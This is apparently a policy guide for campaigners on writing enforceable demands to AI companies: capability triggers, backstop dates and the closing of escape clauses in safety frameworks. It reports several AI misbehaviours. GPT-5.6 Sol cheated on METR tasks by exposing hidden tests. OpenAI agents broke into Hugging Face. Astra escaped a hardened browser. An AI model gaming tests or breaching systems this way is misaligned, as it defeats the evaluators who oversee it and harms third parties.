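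The security system is the hardest case because even a fair deadline leaves a year or more of releases uncovered. A campaign can ask for a smaller protection first. Suppose it launches on 1 February 2027 and wants an outside firm to examine a new system for guarding model weights. It could ask the company to name the firm by 1 March, publish the list of what the firm will check by 1 May, and cut the number of staff who can copy the weights by 1 August, with the firm publicly confirming the cut. The firm's signed opinion on the finished system would be due on 1 February 2028. By Epoch AI's figures, the lead would have changed about seven times by then, but the company's first public deadline would have come after four weeks.

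## Tying a demand to a capability instead of a date

A fixed deadline stays the same no matter how quickly a company's models become dangerous. Suppose a campaign had asked OpenAI in February 2026 to put much stronger protections against cyberattacks in place within twelve months. In September, five months before that deadline, OpenAI released a model that it rated at its highest level of cyber danger. If the campaign had instead asked for the protections as soon as any OpenAI model reached that level, it would not have had to guess in February how quickly the models would improve.

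A promise tied to a capability is called an if-then commitment. If a model can do some stated dangerous thing, the company adds a safeguard or stops. The event that starts the obligation is the trigger. Anthropic built its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on this principle in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model with enough knowledge of biology to help somebody make a dangerous weapon. The company would then have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. It grouped these protections into "AI Safety Levels", defining level 3 in detail but leaving level 4 and above largely blank, hoping to know more by the time it needed them.

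OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model makes a new kind of threat possible, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. Severe harm here means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

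### Why a trigger can beat a date

The best argument for triggers is that they match the effort required of a company to the risk its models pose. A company whose models can't help anyone attack a power grid doesn't have to build defences for models that can, and a company that gets there sooner than expected has to act sooner. A trigger also makes agreement easier, because the two sides don't have to settle on a forecast first, as they would with a date. An executive who thinks dangerous models are twenty years off and a campaigner who expects them next spring can accept the same demand, because the executive expects it to require nothing for twenty years.

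There is some evidence that triggers lead companies to act. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that block dangerous content, to meet level 3, which it put into effect in May 2025. Within months of the policy's launch, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and governments in California, New York and the European Union later started to require such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway. But staff probably take a safeguard more seriously when they can't launch a product without it.

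### Who decides that a trigger has fired

With most if-then commitments, the company chooses the test, runs it, interprets the result and announces whether the condition has been met. Campaigners can use satellite images to contradict a soy trader's claims about deforestation. They have no comparable evidence when an AI company announces nothing, so they can't tell whether its model is harmless or the company hasn't tested it thoroughly.

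The company also has a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work on AI policy at the research centre GovAI, write that Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Even an honest company may not know whether its model has passed a threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model is clearly close but nobody can say whether it has passed. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions is easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in real laboratories to find out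 more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Tests are more likely to understate what a model can do than to overstate it. OpenAI treats any one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw them out after release. It also lists the danger of "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a test than in real use. A drafter therefore has more reason to trust a test that finds a dangerous ability than one that doesn't.

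Companies have behaved better than the incentive would suggest. Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, and OpenAI has done the same. But Anthropic could meet level 3 at what it calls a reasonable cost. Companies are probably most tempted to stay silent when passing a threshold would require a halt, and they have given outsiders much less information about those cases.

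### The six parts of a trigger

A trigger needs more parts than a date does, and a company can exploit any part that the drafter leaves out. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is one of the more carefully written examples:

| Part | What OpenAI's framework provides |
|---|---|
| The capability | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal |
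| The test | Automated tests, with deeper study by experts if needed, and a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence |
| Who runs it | OpenAI, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who declares the result | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders; senior management can reject its recommendations |
| Time allowed afterwards | None: OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
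| Default if the test is inconclusive | None: the group may ask for more research |

The capability is far more specific than "dangerous", though "many" and "well-defended" still leave room for argument. The test for it is looser. OpenAI sensibly decides beforehand what scores on the automated tests would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, but the group can weigh those scores against anything else it considers relevant. Everyone who declares the result works for the company. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove management's power to overrule the group.

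The default, which determines what the company does when a test result is inconclusive, is the easiest part of a trigger to forget. A company that can carry on after an inconclusive result benefits from a weak test, while one that must apply the safeguard has a reason to pay for a better test. A campaign that can win only one change to a company's trigger should probably ask for the safeguard to be the default.

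### One model, three results

In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its usual metric, the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

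Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of 24 hours or more. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model packed code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

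| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does a 24-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure | Yes |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than a year. A 24-hour trigger is also at the upper limit of the task set, in which no task takes longer than a day.

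If the demand had specified METR's standard method, the result would have been unambiguous, and the trigger would not have fired. But the drafter should first ask what the trigger is for. If the worry is that AI will take over long research projects, counting cheating as failure makes sense, because the model didn't do the work. If the worry is cyberattacks, counting cheating as failure lowers a model's score for breaking into the test, which is close to the ability the trigger should detect.

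A cautious drafter could use the upper end of the interval instead, so that the trigger fires unless METR is confident that the horizon is below 24 hours. That rule would have fired here, since the upper end was 40 hours, but it would also fire for much weaker models. The upper end was about 3.5 times METR's estimate. If that ratio held for other models, an estimated horizon of around seven hours would set off the trigger (24 ÷ 3.5 = 6.9), and the company could fairly call that a false alarm. A sensitive trigger therefore works best with a modest consequence, such as a further test by a second evaluator.

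Naming an outside evaluator doesn't fully settle who declares the result either. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A demand can ask for a contract that lets the evaluator publish, without the company's approval, one sentence saying whether the trigger has been met.

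METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but a campaign can't write a trigger around it, because nobody could have predicted what METR would conclude.

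### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's cyber levels show what happens when a capability trigger takes effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated, as a precaution, as High for cyberattacks. That level calls for tighter security, protection against misuse by customers, and safeguards against the model itself acting wrongly when many OpenAI staff use it. OpenAI says it has strengthened these protections with every launch since.

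On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. The monitoring had a real cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring of this kind uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the company spends on running the monitored models.

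OpenAI might have paused training that summer even if it had never written a capability threshold. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It attributes the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), places the two-week pause after the incident and says the company paused to secure its training systems.

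On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Since Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Human experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. Outsiders know all this only because OpenAI published it.

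In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined to give a release date. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it warned other customers that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work.

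The framework's strongest clause, on halting development, seems never to have had a visible effect. OpenAI described partial pauses but never announced a complete halt, and it restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before the declaration. It could argue that the clause didn't apply to a model it merely suspected of being Critical, and that the safeguards were ready by 1 September. The clause also requires OpenAI only to have "specified" the safeguards before continuing, although another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. An outsider could not show whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

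A demand could be triggered by "cannot rule out" instead of "Critical", since the earlier phrase appeared 25 days before the declaration and was just as easy to see. That would give the company less time to finish its preparations before making the formal announcement. The demand should also specify which version of the framework applies. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document when a model reached that level. OpenAI judged that model, Astra, by the 2025 definitions.

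### How companies weakened their promises to pause

The campaign website *Do not accept* quotes a promise from Anthropic's first policy: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026.

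The promise had always included an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. From the second version, it could lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, when any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

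The 2026 rewrite reversed the starting point. Under the old policy Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version, promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models that could do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

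- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then delays until it matches them.

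Outsiders can't tell when either promise applies, because both depend on what Anthropic knows and believes about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information about rivals itself. The first promise may also seldom apply, because the leader on Epoch AI's index changes about every seven weeks.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company pauses and the rest carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argues that government action has been slow and that some of the safeguards it once had in mind are beyond any single company. According to a RAND report it cites, the highest grade of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

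These are serious reasons, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any rival's conduct had made it harder to keep. Defenders can reply that this is the right moment, since a company that rewrites its rules in the middle of a crisis looks much worse. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still worry that a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk, and then justifies releasing the model, will not cause the alarm that a pause would have.

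Anthropic lost some trust over the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote about it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. According to the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. The lesson for campaigners is that assurances from staff don't make a pledge any firmer than its text.

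Anthropic has also changed a threshold, which can weaken a promise even if the promise itself stays the same. The February 2026 version set the trigger for automated research at a model able to compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic revised this in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the trigger isn't met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools are making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". It probably is difficult, and the July text is more detailed than the February one. But a campaign that had built a demand on this trigger would have had three versions of it in less than five months.

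OpenAI's framework also has a clause about rivals' conduct. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it has rigorously confirmed the facts and the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. Outsiders could at least check for the public admission, which makes this clause better than one a company can use without telling anyone.

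Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that some of the four companies cited competitors' conduct, and its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so the grades may be harsher than another panel would give. However, Anthropic's own documents clearly show the change there.

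Pauses still happen without a pledge. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a proactive step and said that no particular danger had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these steps, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The November pause relied on Anthropic being willing, so the company can end it at any time without breaking a promise.

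### A trigger with a backstop date

A drafter who wants effort to follow risk, but doesn't want to depend on the company's announcement, can tie the demand to both a capability and a date. The obligation begins when the company reaches the capability or on the fixed date, whichever comes first. A company that never announces it has reached the capability still has to act by that date.

Take the demand for an outside firm's signed opinion on how a company guards its model weights, which the campaign wanted by 1 February 2028. As a hybrid, it would require the company to publish the opinion by the earliest of these:

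- 30 days after the company, or a named outside evaluator, first says that it cannot rule out Critical cyber abilities in one of the company's models
- the day on which the public first gets access to that model
- 1 February 2028

In the Astra case, a 30-day period without the middle condition would have let OpenAI release the model before the deadline. Thirty days from 7 August is 6 September, and the release was on 3 September. With the middle condition, OpenAI would have had 27 days. Few firms could examine a security system from scratch in that time, so the campaign should also ask the company to hire the firm now.

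| | Calendar date | Trigger | Earlier of trigger or backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the obligation | A day that everyone knows | A declared capability | Whichever comes first |
| Can outsiders see it start? | Yes | Only if somebody announces it | Yes, by the backstop at the latest |
| Models improve faster than expected | Safeguards come too late | Safeguards come in time, if the company declares promptly | Same as a trigger |
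| Models improve more slowly | Company pays early | Company pays nothing yet | Company pays at the backstop |
| Company stays silent | Makes no difference | Obligation may never start | Obligation starts at the backstop |
| Suits | Documents and tasks that the company can schedule | Costly safeguards that weak models don't need | Safeguards that take a long time to build |

Companies already set dates for work they can plan. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a target of 1 January 2027 for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic describes such targets as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it judged for itself whether it had met this one. It also plans to publish a framework on the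 pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A campaign could ask a company to write a trigger by a set date, even if nobody can set a date for the trigger itself.

The hybrid also has weaknesses. A company may treat the backstop as the real deadline and stop looking for the trigger. A distant backstop gives little protection, since OpenAI first declared a model Critical in cybersecurity only about seven months after it first treated one as High. A near backstop makes the company pay for safeguards that its models may not need yet. When the safeguard costs little, as with an outside opinion on security, the campaign can reasonably insist on an early date.

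The backstop date shouldn't trigger a pause directly, because no company will agree to stop training on 1 February 2028 regardless of what its models can do, and a campaign would struggle to explain why it should. Instead, the date can trigger a less demanding duty to publish an outside evaluator's finding that the company's most capable model is below the threshold. The company would have to pause only if it couldn't produce that finding. Anthropic moved partway towards this in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, because tests fixed in advance could miss new risks. But Anthropic both made and judged that case itself. A campaign would ask for an outsider to sign the case, and for the company to treat "we can't tell" as a failure to make it.

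## Wording that closes escape clauses

A demand can name the company, the action and the date and still fail because of one loose phrase. An escape clause is wording that lets a company claim it kept a pledge without doing what the public thought it had promised. Companies sometimes write such clauses without meaning to. A company may write "as appropriate" because nobody yet knows which tests a future model will need. But the company also interprets the phrase later, often when it has a product ready to launch.

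### The common kinds

Soft verbs are the easiest escape clauses to spot. Food companies "strive" to give their animals good lives, and the AI companies at Seoul agreed "to work toward information sharing". OpenAI writes in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". OpenAI may only have meant that the timing varies, but nobody could show that it had violated that sentence.

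A firm verb doesn't help much if the company decides when it applies. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to have third parties evaluate a model's abilities if "we deem" that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", which leaves OpenAI to judge all three conditions.

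Companies can also leave themselves room to choose what they disclose. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they carried out most of the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help assess a model's risks. A company could read "if at all" as making the explanation itself optional.

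If a pledge doesn't clearly define what it covers, a company can leave a model out of it. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI's excuse for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, that its own reasoning models were better, fits this definition quite well. On that reading, a company could release a very capable model outside the commitments just by having a stronger one. The text also doesn't define "deploying", so a company can relabel a public launch as something else, such as "experimental".

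The last two kinds of escape clause are harder to notice. One is a condition with an ambiguous "and", which leaves unclear whether a duty applies when one condition is met or only when both are. The other is the right to revise, as in the Seoul text, which calls for public reasons but not for notice or a copy of the old wording. Clauses about rivals' conduct, which weakened several promises to pause, are easier to notice because the company usually states the exception openly.

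### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro involved most of these clauses at once.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google lets anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro "Experimental" for free and publishes nothing about safety tests | 0 |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, tells TechCrunch there is no report because the release is "experimental" | 9 |
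| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google has not answered its questions about government testing | 15 |
| 16 April | Google relabels essentially the same model "Preview" and publishes its first model card, which doesn't mention external testing | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds 17 pages on its tests and a mention of "third party external testers", without names | 34 |
| By late June | Google publishes longer reports, still without naming the testers or saying whether governments took part | About 90 |
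| 29 August | PauseAI releases a letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, and Google names some testers | 157 |

Google gave different accounts of the missing card. Doshi said an experimental rollout was a limited release to gather feedback, and that a model card would follow at the "production launch". But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had given the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. Google then published the card with the "Preview" version, before the full launch Doshi had described. So the labels don't explain the timing very well, and public criticism may have led Google to publish the card sooner.

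The first card was short, six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and had only a brief section on safety tests. The 28 April update replaced it at the same web address. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* links to copies that an internet archive saved on 17 April and 2 May. Without the earlier copy, someone opening the card in May could not have known that the first version had not mentioned outside testers.

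The signatories of the August letter came from several political parties and included the former Defence Secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who also signed, compared Google to a carmaker asking drivers to report back when the brakes fail. The letter made the three demands already described, on the definition of deployment, the timeline for reports and the naming of testers.

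Google DeepMind maintained that it was keeping its public commitments, but it gave TIME new details. It said it had shared the model with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release on 25 March.

The accusations are of different strength, and it helps to take them one at a time.

The Seoul companies promised "to publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Google did this 22 days after release. The promise set no deadline, so Google met its literal terms, but anyone who expected the report to help people decide whether to use the model would call it late. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish its report on Deep Research, a research tool, that February. Google's earlier White House pledge was more detailed. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a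 key safety report* that it covered all major releases more powerful than the current state of the art and required the reports to include safety evaluations. The first model card barely included these evaluations, but the passages they quote from the pledge set no deadline either.

Under commitment I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and "should also consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says that it tested the model before release, and nobody outside has shown otherwise. A late report could mean late testing or just late paperwork, so PauseAI rightly claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of this commitment. It later emerged that the UK institute had no access before release, which makes the charge much stronger, because testing after the launch can't influence whether to launch. But "should" and "as appropriate" each make outside evaluation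 optional, so the lack of access still doesn't breach the letter of the commitment.

Commitment VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders are involved. PauseAI called Google's silence an explicit violation, which is mostly right. On the natural reading, "if at all" means that a company need not involve outsiders but still has to say whether it did. The exception for commercial secrets doesn't help Google because it belongs to commitment VII, which covers only the first six commitments. Google's best defence is that commitment VIII has no deadline and doesn't require an explanation for each model. That defence was weak by late June, after reporters had asked directly and Google had published several documents on the model. Google eventually answered through a magazine, five months after the model's release.

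The press coverage also contains mistakes that a company could exploit. TIME and Fortune both wrote in August that the Seoul summit took place in February 2024, but it was in May. TIME also included risk assessments in what the companies had promised to "publicly report", although the pledge doesn't mention them in that sentence. A campaign should quote the pledge itself and take the date from it.

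### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's dispute was about a much more precise document. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. Skipping them could have violated SB 53, a California law that since January had required major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and had banned misleading statements about compliance, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

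The disputed wording is in the table row for models rated High for cyberattacks. The safeguards listed there include "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model acting against its developers' wishes, for example by sabotaging research while OpenAI's staff are using it. The item has no further condition.

In the column beside it, which describes the risk, OpenAI writes that models able to get around its sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise its ability to track all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a serious cyberattack, without a human directing it.

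OpenAI says it meant the phrase to limit the safeguards too, so that a model needs them only if it is both High for cyberattacks and capable of long-range autonomy. It believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks that autonomy. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

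The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, since people look for requirements in the column that lists them. But OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, because the risk it describes requires both abilities. And when the framework came out in April 2025, long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed the misalignment safeguards for High cyber models with the word "probably".

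The evidence on autonomy is also mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks. But a US government testing centre saw it keep making progress after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI thought its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI admits it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It rated the model High for cyberattacks because it couldn't rule that level out, but it treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Had it used "cannot rule out" for both, its own reading would probably have required the safeguards. OpenAI could also have argued that the model can't act autonomously, which is one of the safety arguments its framework lists, but it would have had to do so in a formal report on safeguards.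 Instead, it wrote that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report.

No public ruling has settled the dispute. In February the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. In August OpenAI was still preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

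Attorney General Rob Bonta has since pursued OpenAI over another matter. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) concerns cybersecurity incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. He sued on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI had created a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) links the case to a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. Neither article mentions GPT-5.3-Codex or SB 53, so a win for Bonta wouldn't necessarily show that The Midas Project was right in February.

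### Repairs

| Escape clause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Soft verb | Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" (OpenAI) | OpenAI will assess each model before staff outside the training team use it, and again before release, and will post the dates of both assessments by the day of release. |
| Discretion | Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (Seoul) | Google will give the UK AI Security Institute 20 working days with each model before release. If the institute declines in writing, Google will post its reply. |
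| Optional disclosure | "Explain how, if at all," governments are involved (Seoul) | By the day of release, Google will list every outside body that tested the model and the dates of its access. If there were none, it will write "none". |
| Undefined scope | Models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones (Seoul) | The pledge covers every model that the company offers to the public under a new name or version number. |
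| Relabelling | An "experimental" release (Google) | A model is released on the first day that anyone can use it who is neither on the company's staff nor under contract to test it, whatever the company calls the release. |
| Unclear "and" | Safeguards in one column, "in conjunction with" in the next (OpenAI) | The safeguards apply if a model is (a) rated High for cyberattacks and (b) capable of long-range autonomy. The company will assume (b) until it publishes evidence against it. |
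| Right to revise | Approaches "may evolve", with public reasons (Seoul) | The company will post any change 30 days before it takes effect, with its reasons, and keep every earlier version online at a fixed address. |

The "if at all" clause is easy to fix, and companies have already done something close to it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex names the British and American government testers and describes what they found, including that the British testers developed a way around one of the model's safeguards in about ten hours. Google would have a hard time arguing that merely naming its testers is too sensitive.

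The fix for the unclear "and" follows OpenAI's reading of the rule. A campaign that wants the stricter reading can write that the safeguards apply to every model rated High for cyberattacks, "whether or not it has long-range autonomy". Either wording would have prevented the argument in February. A drafter can also add a general rule that if a sentence has two reasonable readings, the stricter one applies until the company publishes a change.

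The rule for revisions should let changes that only tighten a safeguard take effect immediately. Looser wording shouldn't apply to duties that began under the old text. If an emergency requires a quick change, the company can post the change and its reasons within, say, three days. The rule should also count a new interpretation as a revision. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to publish its reading of "in conjunction with" by 6 January, 30 days before the launch, when outsiders could still have objected.

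Campaigners can use software to watch for unannounced changes themselves, but somebody still has to work out whether each change matters. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, recorded an edit in August to the page for OpenAI's governance framework, but the edit only replaced a link to one article with a link to another. OpenAI helps with this by including a list of key changes in its Preparedness Framework.

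### The hostile reading

Drafters are bad at finding their own escape clauses because they know what they meant. In a hostile reading, a colleague who had no part in the drafting looks for them instead. Ideally, this is someone who has worked on product launches or contracts. The colleague gets the demand, one sentence on its purpose, and an hour to find the easiest way to satisfy the text while defeating the purpose, and then to write the statement in which the company announces that it has complied. The drafter isn't allowed to explain anything.

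The precise demand on Google DeepMind from earlier makes a good test. Google was to post the results of its dangerous-capability tests for each new Gemini model on its model-card page, no later than the day the public could first use the model. A hostile colleague might suggest that Google:

1. give the next model a name other than Gemini
2. open it first to two million "trusted testers", who sign up for free and so aren't quite the public
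3. post the results for an earlier version of the model
4. run one easy test and report that it went well
5. post everything on time and delete it a week later.

The table's definition of release addresses the second suggestion. The rest of the demand could become: "By the day of release, Google DeepMind will post the results of its tests for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and acting without human control. It will do this for every new AI model, test the version it releases, and keep the results online."

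This closes the first, third and fifth gaps but only part of the fourth, because Google could still run one easy test in each area. Adding adjectives such as "rigorous" won't help much, because Google would get to interpret those too. Outsiders need some way to judge the tests, so the drafter has to ask for different evidence, such as a named evaluator's report.

When a suggested dodge would get around the wording, the drafter can close the gap or deliberately leave it open. The drafter can reasonably stop once every remaining dodge would hurt the company more than complying, or would look ridiculous in a newspaper. For example, a company would probably regret renaming its flagship product to avoid a safety report. Calling a public release "experimental" would do it no harm, so the drafter has to close that gap.

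The same exercise is worth doing on any pledge that a company offers in reply. When the Midas Project asked Cognition for a safety policy and got an acceptable use policy, the difference was obvious. The next offer may be much closer to the demand, perhaps with one added "where feasible", and campaigners who have just won something will want to announce it.

### What tight wording costs

Each escape clause that a campaign closes gives a company another reason to refuse. A company that would tell the public who tested its models may hesitate to give an institute 20 working days of access before every launch, because the institute might be busy and a rival might launch first. Some discretion is also reasonable, since detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker. The Seoul companies were right to want an exception for information that increases risk. A campaign can keep this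 exception and still limit its use by requiring the company to mark what it left out, give the reason, and send the full version to a named government body.

Precise wording can also lead companies to promise less. In February, OpenAI was accused of breaking the law because its published table was specific enough for outsiders to check. Under SB 53, a company chooses its own safety plan and must then follow it, which Johnston called a low floor. That gives every company a reason to make its next plan vaguer. There isn't much evidence yet that this is happening, although Anthropic's compliance document for the law was thinner than its voluntary policy. Campaigners can reduce the incentive by criticising companies that make no checkable promises at least as loudly as those that break them.

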